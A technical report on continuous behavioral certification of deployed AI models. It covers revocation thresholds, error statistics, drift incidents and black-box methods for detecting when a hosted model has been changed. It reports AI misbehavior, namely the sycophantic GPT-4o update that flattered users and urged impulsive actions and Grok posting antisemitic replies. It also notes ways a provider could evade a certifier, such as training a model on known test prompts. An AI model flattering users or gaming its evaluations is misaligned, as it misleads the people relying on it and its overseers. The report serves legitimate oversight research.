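# Designing revocation thresholds for the continuous behavioral certification of deployed AI models

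## What it means to certify a deployed model continuously

A continuous behavioral certificate is a statement by an outside body, the *certifier*, that an AI model in public use still behaves within agreed limits. The certifier keeps testing the model for as long as the certificate runs, and can suspend or revoke the certificate if the results get bad enough. The organization that runs the model and can change it is the *provider*. Most of the difficulty is in deciding in advance how much worse the model may get, and how sure the certifier should be that it has got worse, before the certifier withdraws the certificate from a working product.

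An ordinary product, such as a kettle, seldom changes after it passes a safety test. But most people use a large AI model over the internet, through a system on the provider's machines. That system consists of the trained model, the standing instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation, the filters that screen questions and answers, and the servers that run it all. The provider can change any of these at any time without telling anyone or changing the product's name. It may intend to change the model's behavior, or it may only want to run the same model more cheaply and change the behavior by accident, but in both cases people are then using a different system from the one the certifier last tested.

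A certificate goes out of date even if the provider changes nothing, because the people the model serves change too. A hospital may use a diagnostic model on patients quite unlike those in the model's trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a research program on this problem, and FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists the program's aims as detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs, and understanding why its performance changed.

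Attackers are a harder case, since they look for the inputs on which a model fails. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of axioms cannot yield a complete and consistent theory of mathematics. Adding an axiom to close one gap leaves another, and the same is true of patching a model's guardrails. In a release of June 9, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, concluded that developers should replace "one and done" security with a constant search for new attacks, continuous updates against the attacks they find, and quick recovery when one succeeds.

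The theorem shows that successful prompts exist, but it doesn't establish how rare they are. It rules out an honest certificate of zero failures on all possible prompts, but not a certificate that already allows for a small rate of failure. The remedy matters more for certification. A provider that follows NIST's advice, which is good security practice, will change its guardrails constantly, and the certifier has reason to keep retesting because each change makes the model in public use differ from the one it tested.

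### A model certified at 1%

Suppose a certifier has certified a model on the condition that it complies with at most 1% of harmful requests. The model's *behavior rate* is the share of test prompts on which it does the monitored thing, in this case complying with a harmful request. The *limit* is the worst behavior rate the certificate permits, which here is 1%. The certifier measured a rate of 0.6% before issuing the certificate, and this is the *baseline*. Every week since then, the certifier has sent the model 2,000 fresh prompts and counted the harmful answers.

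A model still at its baseline will give an average of 12 harmful answers a week, and a model exactly at the limit will give an average of 20. If each prompt is an independent draw, the baseline model's weekly count will fall between 8 and 16 about four weeks in five, and outside that range about one week in five, even though the model has not changed. This variation in the measurements while the underlying behavior stays the same is called *fluctuation*. *Drift* is a real change in the underlying behavior, whether sudden or gradual, intended or not.

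A model can drift without breaking the terms of its certificate. If its true rate rises from 0.6% to 0.8%, it has drifted but is still within the limit. The certifier decides whether to act on such drift by setting a *tolerance*, the amount of change from the baseline that it allows without taking action. With a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, the certifier takes no action at 0.8% but examines the model more closely at 0.9%, even though the model is still within the limit.

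A certifier uses the same weekly count to judge whether the model has changed since certification and whether it is now worse than the limit. The strength of the evidence can differ greatly between the two. Suppose the certifier finds 23 harmful answers out of 2,000 this week. A model still at 0.6% would produce 23 or more in only about 0.3% of weeks, so something has very probably changed. But a model exactly at the 1% limit would produce 23 or more in about 28% of weeks, so the count is only weak evidence of a breach, even though the observed rate of 1.15% is above the limit.

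### False alarms and misses

The certifier can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a signal of drift or breach when the model is within its limits. It may take a lawful product away from customers, and after several false alarms a provider will stop taking the certifier seriously. A *miss* is a failure to signal when the model has drifted outside its limits, and it leaves people relying on a certificate that no longer describes the model.

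Under the simplest rule, the certifier signals whenever the weekly count exceeds a fixed number. The table gives the chance of a false alarm and of a miss in a single week for three such numbers. The false-alarm rates are for a model still at its 0.6% baseline, and the miss rates are for one that has drifted to 1.5%, one and a half times what the certificate permits.

| Certifier signals when the count exceeds | False alarm (true rate 0.6%) | Miss (true rate 1.5%) |
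|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 24 | 0.07% | 16% |

Each step down the table reduces false alarms but increases misses. The healthy model's counts scatter around 12 and the drifted model's around 30, and the two ranges overlap, so a count in the overlap could have come from either model. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and the certifier needs more data to reduce both. If it pools four weeks, for instance, it has 8,000 prompts, and with a signal at more than 80 harmful answers, both error rates fall below 1 in 5,000. Collecting that much data requires either four times as much weekly testing or a month's wait.

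The middle row uses the most natural threshold, since 20 in 2,000 is exactly 1%, but it performs less well than it appears to. The certifier runs the test every week, and a 1.1% weekly chance of a false alarm means that a model that never changes has about a 45% chance of at least one in a year. A model whose true rate is exactly 1%, which the certificate permits, would set off the signal in 44% of weeks. Smaller breaches are also much harder to catch than the one in the table. At a true rate of 1.2%, the same rule misses the breach about 24% of the time. Control charts and sequential tests are statistical methods designed for repeated testing, and they do a good deal better than a fixed threshold applied to each week's results separately.

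### From a count to a sanction

A weekly count has no effect until somebody acts on it. There are five steps between running the test prompts and revoking a certificate, and a certifier has to write a rule for each.

1. Measure. The certifier sends the prompts, decides which answers count as harmful, and arrives at a number such as 23.
2. Test. It works out how surprising that number would be if the model were still at its baseline, or still within its limit.
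3. Compare with a cut-off. It sets the strength of the evidence against a threshold that it fixed beforehand.
4. Sanction. Past the cut-off, it may warn the provider, or order a *suspension*, a temporary loss of the certificate while someone examines or repairs the problem. *Revocation* is the heavier penalty, under which the provider has no certificate until the certifier has certified the model again.
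5. Reinstate. It decides what evidence the provider must produce to get a suspended certificate back.

The five steps depend on each other. A certifier whose only sanction is revocation will want very strong evidence before using it, and will therefore miss more failures. One that can impose a short suspension and lift it within days can set a lower threshold for acting. The provider has an incentive to distort any of the five steps, starting with the certifier's choice of prompts.

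### What exists today

Present certificates involve far less testing than 2,000 prompts a week. The closest to a behavioral certificate is probably AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (models that call tools and carry out tasks) from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also insures agents. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, announced that companies in its public registry of security credentials could add AIUC-1 certification to their listings. It described the certification as based on quarterly red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical testing at least every 3 months. Fin also tells buyers that the certification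 is a "point-in-time assessment" and that they should monitor the agent themselves after deployment.

Quarterly testing is better than testing once, but a provider that altered its agent the day after one round could run the altered agent for nearly three months before the next. In that time, the certifier in the running example would have sent some 26,000 prompts. The size of each round also matters. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if spread evenly. An agent with a 0.6% failure rate would fail two or three of 417 tests, and an agent with a 1% rate would fail about four. Testing on this scale will expose an agent that misbehaves often, but it cannot distinguish an agent at the baseline from one at the limit in an example like the one above.

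The other widely discussed certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organizations against it. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes clauses on surveillance, recertification and special audits, and on suspending, withdrawing or reducing the scope of a certificate, so the legal provisions for continuing certification exist. The schedule is slow. *Module 5*, startiso's training course for applicants, describes a three-year cycle in which a surveillance audit typically takes 30 to 40% of the days of the main certification audit. The auditors examine management reviews, complaints and corrective actions, all of which an organization could keep in good order while its model's behavior rate doubled.

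Medicine is moving closer to continuous measurement. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request included strategies for detecting and mitigating changes in performance over time. ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, announced on December 3, 2026 that the FDA had chosen it to monitor the real-world performance of such devices. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already described the work at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the evaluation framework, and that Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value.

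The fullest account of the plan comes from a physician's news site, so it deserves some caution. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, recruit for it until March 2027, analyze more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish the results on public dashboards. Yesil calls this infrastructure building rather than instant enforcement. In the terms used above, the plan covers measurement and perhaps testing, and leaves the sanction to others. Schabacker seems well aware of this gap, since he asked the conference, "Who has the authority?" According to Health Data Management, a hospital has to settle who may override a device on the spot, who may suspend it across a unit, and who decides that it is safe to bring back.

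A scheme of weekly tests would also need many certifiers to run them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects that the market will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Independent third parties, the firms that could act as certifiers, make up a relatively small portion of that market.

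*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, January 2026) comes nearest to a full design for a revocable certificate. It treats permission to operate as a continuing state. An authority would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and would approve it only if the lowest of the five scores reached a threshold, τ, set for that jurisdiction and field of use. The authority would then issue a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. It could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, if the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators moved the threshold. Suspension or revocation would be automatic if a score fell below its threshold. The authority would publish every revocation in a public log.

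For deployments that bear on human safety, Saparning adds a stricter condition that the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the threshold. This may well be prudent for a first approval, but it would work badly as a weekly test. For a rate of harmful answers, where lower is better, the equivalent rule is that the upper end of the interval must stay below the limit. In the running example, 12 harmful answers in 2,000 give a 95% interval that reaches about 1.05%, so the model would lose its certificate after an exactly average week. A model that never left its baseline would fail about 54% of the weekly tests. Pooling four weeks makes the rule workable, since 48 harmful answers in 8,000 give an interval that ends near 0.8%. The strictness of a threshold therefore depends heavily on how much data the certifier uses, which Saparning's proposal does not specify.

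It also does not set a value for τ, leaving that to regulators. For AIUC-1, which is already in use, the Cloud Security Alliance and Fin both give testing intervals, but neither gives the failure rate at which an agent would lose its certificate. AIUC's full standard may contain such a number, and so may certificates from HITRUST or IEEE or under the EU's AI Act. So far, this report has found no published numerical revocation threshold for the behavior of a deployed model.

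## How behavior changes, and how much it varies when nothing has changed

To judge a weekly count of 23 harmful answers, the certifier needs to know which kinds of change alter a model's behavior and how much the count varies when nothing has changed.

### What makes a model drift

The most obvious cause of drift is a change to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, each involving new training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

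Changing the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, is much easier. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added on April 16, 2026, that told Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no problems, but a broader set then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20.

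Providers also compress models to save money, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites earlier research in which compressed models matched the originals on average accuracy but disagreed with them on a substantial share of individual questions. A certifier that tracks only average accuracy could miss such a change. The same paper also cites a study in which switching the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points.

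Tools can change a model's behavior through the material they bring in, and search results keep changing even if nobody modifies the model. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI's Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

When the mix of users changes, the rate of harm in actual use changes too, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI noted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Suppose a model complies with 0.3% of harmful requests of one kind and 1.8% of another. If the first kind makes up 80% of the harmful requests that users send, the overall rate is 0.6%, but with an even split it is 1.05%, which is above the limit. A certifier whose test prompts kept the original 80/20 mix would still measure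 0.6%. The certifier therefore has to update the mix occasionally, and each update changes the measured rate for reasons unrelated to the provider.

### Anthropic's server bugs

Anthropic's technical account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes three server bugs that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 then sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

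Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first bug. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

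A certifier might well have missed it too. Suppose a similar fault raised the certified model's behavior rate fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%, on the affected requests. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would be 0.62%, which no weekly test of 2,000 prompts could distinguish from 0.6%. If 16% were affected, it would be 0.98%, just inside the limit, although some users would be getting a model that showed the behavior at three times the permitted rate. The harm would also be uneven, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

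The results would also have depended on where the certifier sent its prompts. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. A certifier testing through either service would have seen almost no sign of the error. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic traced complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, but its API, through which other companies' software calls the model, was unaffected. A certificate should therefore name the product it covers, and the certifier should access that product the way users do.

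### Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed its prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

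Grok's behavior was worse in July. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. on July 7, another update restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

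Sixteen hours is about a tenth of a week, so a certifier that sends all its prompts in one short sitting, at a random time each week, would have had roughly a 10% chance of testing while the update was live. If it had spread 2,000 prompts evenly over the week, about 190 would have fallen in those hours. If the behavior rate had risen to 10% during that time, those 190 prompts would have produced about 19 harmful answers instead of one, bringing the week's count to around 30. Spreading the prompts makes a short, severe failure visible at no extra cost, but in this case a weekly total could easily have arrived after xAI had already acted.

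### GPT-4o and the behavior nobody measured

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

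Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. It now thinks several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

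A certificate like the one in the running example could have remained valid throughout. It limits only compliance with harmful requests, and a model can flatter people who ask ordinary questions while refusing harmful requests as often as before. The certifier can measure more behaviors, but each extra test adds false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with the 1.1% weekly false-alarm rate of the simple rule above, a model that never changed would set off at least one alarm in about 20% of weeks.

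### Random words and busy servers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how random sampling affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to each of four open models 20 times, at different temperatures and with different random seeds, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict, and requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. The overall refusal rate varies much less, because flips in opposite directions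 largely cancel, but a single answer does not reliably show how a model treats a borderline prompt. All four models were small, so larger ones may vary less.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation. Between 5 and 12% of Larsen's prompts still flipped, partly because the grader was inconsistent and probably also because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order of the additions. An answer may therefore depend on which other requests are on the server, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). This suggests that the effect matters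 most when a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply.

Providers could prevent this by making computation repeatable, but few are likely to do so in ordinary service because it can greatly reduce throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed repeatable computation cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

Servers also save work by reusing stored computations for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared stored with fresh computation on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature 0. The two led to different outputs in 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82% with 4-bit weights. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

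Outsiders can observe some of this variation by repeating a prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (January 2026), Nicholson ran each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0 and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored 0.24, and llama3.1-8b, running on Nicholson's own server, scored 0.09. Over 30 runs, a score of 0.24 means about seven distinct answers, while a perfectly repeatable model would give one answer and score 0.03.

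More importantly for a certifier, Nicholson compared the wording of answers, not their meaning. Two refusals that differ by a single word count as distinct answers. The study is good evidence that supposedly deterministic settings do not guarantee identical text, but it does not show how much a behavior rate will vary.

Model performance may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. Its weekly average score barely changed and showed no trend. Within each week, though, the score rose and fell in a pattern that accounted for about 20% of the variance and swung by about 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers reduce model quality when servers are busy. Anthropic has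 denied doing this with its own models, and results from one physics question are weak evidence about refusals. Still, a certifier can guard against such a pattern by covering every hour and day of the week in each measurement.

### The standard error in the running example

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If a certifier draws *n* prompts independently and the true rate is *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the certified model, this is √(0.006 × 0.994 / 2,000) = 0.0017, or 0.17 percentage points. That equals about 3.5 harmful answers above or below the expected weekly count of 12.

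This formula already includes the variation from the model's random sampling of words, as long as the certifier draws fresh prompts every time. Reusing a fixed set of prompts gives a different result. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) provides the statistics for both cases. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

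Suppose the 0.6% comes entirely from 1% of prompts, each of which gets a harmful answer 60% of the time. A fixed set of 2,000 might contain 20 such prompts. The count would then vary only because the model's answers to those 20 differ from run to run, and the standard error would be 0.11 percentage points. With fresh prompts each week, the number of such prompts also varies, which raises the standard error back to 0.17 points. A fixed set is therefore better for detecting a change in the model, but its result applies only to those 2,000 prompts, and a provider that learned what they were could train the model to refuse them.

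**Related prompts.** Certifiers often write a few requests and reword each one many times, which takes less work than writing 2,000 separate requests. If the model answers one version harmfully, it is more likely to answer the others harmfully too, so the tenth version adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. ρ is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

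If the 2,000 prompts form 200 families of ten and ρ is 0.3, the variance multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.33 points, and the prompts are equivalent to only about 540 independent ones. Under the simple rule of signaling at more than 20 harmful answers, a model still at its baseline would cause a false alarm in roughly one week in ten, instead of one in ninety.

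Sending the same prompt many times has the same drawback. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reanalyzed answers to 250 questions about brands and found that one or two runs per question gave acceptable reliability, because answers varied much more between questions than between runs of the same question. Żatuchin's company sells such audits, and the paper's first version included figures from synthetic data, which the corrected version withdraws. The result is still plausible, and it favors spending a testing budget on new prompts.

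**Grader error.** Having people read 2,000 answers a week is expensive, so the certifier will probably use another language model to grade them. When Larsen compared two graders, they gave the same verdict on 89.1% of answers. For one model, 32% of prompts flipped under one grader and 27.3% under the other.

When the behavior is rare, most grading errors come from harmless answers, because there are so many more of them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In an average week it will catch about 11 of the 12 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 1,988. The total is about 21, or 1.04%, so a model comfortably within its limit appears to breach it.

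A certifier that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005)

This corrects the average but leaves the extra noise, and the standard error becomes 0.25 points. In practice the certifier also has to estimate the 0.5%. If it does so by hand-checking 2,000 harmless answers, the standard error rises to 0.31 points. The error in that estimate is the same every week, so testing for longer doesn't reduce it.

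| Conditions for a weekly test of 2,000 prompts | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Independent prompts, perfect grader | 0.17 |
| Independent prompts, grader with known error rates | 0.25 |
| Independent prompts, grader's false flags estimated by hand | 0.31 |
| Families of ten related prompts, perfect grader | 0.33 |
| Families of ten, grader's false flags estimated by hand | 0.42 |

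The baseline and the limit are only 0.4 points apart, so under the conditions in the last row one standard error is larger than the gap. The values of ρ and the grader's error rates are invented, but none is extreme. People could partly correct the grader's errors by reading every answer it flags, only about 21 a week. Careful readers would remove most of the false flags.

A new version of the grader can also change the reported count, even when the certified model stays the same. If an update raised the grader's false flags from 0.5% to 0.7% of harmless answers, the average reported count would rise from about 21 to 25. A certifier that rents its grader from an AI company should expect it to drift for the same reasons as other models.

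### Estimating the baseline

One week's test gives a poor baseline. Twelve harmful answers in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.34% to 1.05%. Eight weeks of testing would give 16,000 prompts and, if they were all independent, reduce the standard error to 0.06 percentage points.

Repeated weeks also let the certifier check that assumption. Suppose the eight counts are 5, 19, 11, 6, 22, 9, 7 and 17. Their average is 12, as expected, but their variance is 42 instead of the roughly 12 that independent prompts to an unchanging model would give. Something other than chance is also moving the counts, such as related prompts or server conditions. The certifier should then plan for a typical weekly deviation of about 6.5 harmful answers instead of 3.5, and use a baseline standard error of 0.11 points instead of 0.06. If the extra variation comes from differences between weeks, sending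 more prompts per week will do little to reduce it, and the certifier will need more weeks.

Eight weeks of data give a better estimate of the average than of the spread. By the usual formula, the true weekly standard deviation could be anywhere from about 4 to 13. A cautious certifier would treat its first thresholds as provisional and revise its estimate of the spread as data accumulate, perhaps for several months.

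The provider should avoid changing the system during the baseline period, or at least log every change. Otherwise the certifier may mistake drift for fluctuation and overestimate how much the system normally fluctuates, which would hide later drift as well.

### Why the reference has to stay fixed

A certifier that compares each week only with the few weeks before it can miss slow drift completely. If a model's rate starts at 0.6% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a week, it will reach 1.64% after a year, but it will never be more than about 0.09 points above its average for the previous eight weeks, which is far too little to notice. The certifier should keep the original baseline for comparison even when it has good reason to calculate a new one, and a provider has an obvious interest in getting it to stop using the original.

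The original count isn't enough to explain a later change. If the count goes from 12 to 20, the model may have become worse, the new prompts may be harder, or the grader may be stricter, and any of these can leave the same entry in the record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove more generally that if two situations produce identical records and the system has drifted in only one, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Their proof concerns monitors that must never be wrong, so it doesn't rule out good statistical guesses, but it means that some cases need information from outside the record.

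A certifier can get much of that information fairly cheaply. To check the grader, it can keep a few thousand old answers that people have labeled and have the grader mark them again every week. Any change in those marks comes from the grader. To check the prompts, it can send each week's set to a second model whose weights it holds and never changes. Such a model can be very stable. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that repeated runs reproduced every token when the reuse of stored computations was turned off and requests were sent one at a time. If both models' counts jump in the same week, the likely cause is harder prompts or a stricter grader. If only the certified model's count jumps, the certifier has good reason to look for a change in the provider's system.

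## Detecting that a certified model has been changed

Waiting for a jump in the certified model's count is a slow and expensive way to learn that the provider has changed something. Cheaper tests can detect the change directly without harmful prompts, and a certifier can run some of them every hour for a few dollars a year. These tests show that the model is different, but not whether it behaves worse, better or the same as before.

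### Why a change is not a breach

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) separate two claims behind any certificate for a hosted model: that some system passed the tests, and that people who use the same model name today get that system. Routine updates under an unchanged name undermine the second claim. They count safety improvements among these updates and conclude that a changed system needs to be certified again.

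That rule would be unworkable if the certifier applied it to every change. OpenAI's older programming interface attaches a code to each answer, and OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that produced the answer. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The name with the fewest codes, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different ones, and the name with the most returned 223. A certificate that lapsed with every new code would have lapsed at least 36 times in two months, even for a version that OpenAI presents as fixed.

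Revoking a certificate because the model changed would also punish the wrong providers. A provider that follows NIST's advice and patches its guardrails quickly will keep changing its model, while one that leaves a known hole open may change nothing. In the running example, a provider would lose its certificate for a patch that cut the behavior rate from 0.6% to 0.3%, but would keep it if attackers found a new trick that pushed the rate past 1% without any change to the model.

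The certifier should act on a detected change because its earlier measurements may no longer describe the model. Suppose it pools four weeks of tests, at 2,000 prompts a week, and raises an alarm if more than 80 of the 8,000 answers are harmful. If the model's rate of harmful answers jumps from 0.6% to 1.5% at the start of the fourth week, the pooled count will average 66 (36 from the three old weeks and 30 from the new one), well below the cut-off. A certifier that knows when the change happened can discard the old weeks and send 8,000 new prompts at once, which will produce an average of 120 harmful answers.

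A detected change is a good reason to retest the model. A false alarm only requires running some extra prompts, so the certifier can make the change test much more sensitive than any rule for revoking a certificate.

### Border Input Tracking

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a test that uses few tokens and needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts after which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely.

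A model gives every candidate token a score. If only the top two matter, the gap between their scores is *d* and the temperature is *T*, the model picks the leading token with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

At an exact tie, *d* is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. If a slight change to the weights moves *d* to 0.01, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough.

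Most prompts have no tie, and for them a low temperature hides small changes. If the leading token is ahead by 2, a shift to 2.01 has no visible effect at a temperature of 0.001, because the model picks the same token every time before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. With two tokens, the squared ratio of signal to noise in each sample comes to

δ² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *T*²

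where δ is the shift in the gap and *p* is the leading token's probability. At a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the ratio goes to zero.

Exact ties are common, even though scores can take any value and should almost never match. The ties probably come from rounding and the same server noise that makes answers vary at temperature 0.

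The procedure has four steps.

1. Search. The tester sends many one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows. It keeps the prompts that get more than one answer, which are the *border inputs*. Three tries will catch three-quarters of the evenly tied prompts.
2. Record. It picks five border inputs, sends each one 50 times and stores the answers.
3. Check. An hour or a day later, it sends each of the five prompts three more times.
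4. Compare. In the simplest version, it declares a change if any answer appears in the old set but not the new one, or the other way round.

The simplest version needs more than three samples per prompt. An unchanged model with an even tie gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so with five prompts the rule would raise a false alarm in about 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how far the share of each answer has moved, averaged over the five prompts. The measure is 0 if the shares match, and 0.5 if a model that used to split evenly between two answers now always gives one of them. A certifier could also keep the simple rule and send each prompt 20 times, which would reduce false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 checks. That figure assumes even ties, because an answer that the model gives one time in ten would be missing from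 20 samples about 12% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT in the laboratory on nine open models of up to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by further training, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT reached 0.90 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The closest competing method that uses only answers reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of training on one example.

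They also ran two live studies on different sets of endpoints, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. In the first, they searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 73 to 78% of them, depending on how hard they looked. In the second, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Only one of the eight is directly confirmed, by a public changelog in which the hosting company Together AI had announced that requests for one Mistral model would go to a different, larger model. Two more may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model, and the other five are unexplained.

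It is less clear how well B3IT would work on the models a certifier is most likely to meet. The search left out endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, which excluded many of the most capable models. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the tester couldn't see the first token, and many leading models now reason before they answer.

### Tests that use more information

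Some services report the log probabilities behind an answer along with the answer itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to build an even cheaper test. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These vary from one request to the next, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the averages at two different times. Because log probabilities are continuous, they shift even when a change to the model is too small to alter the returned token.

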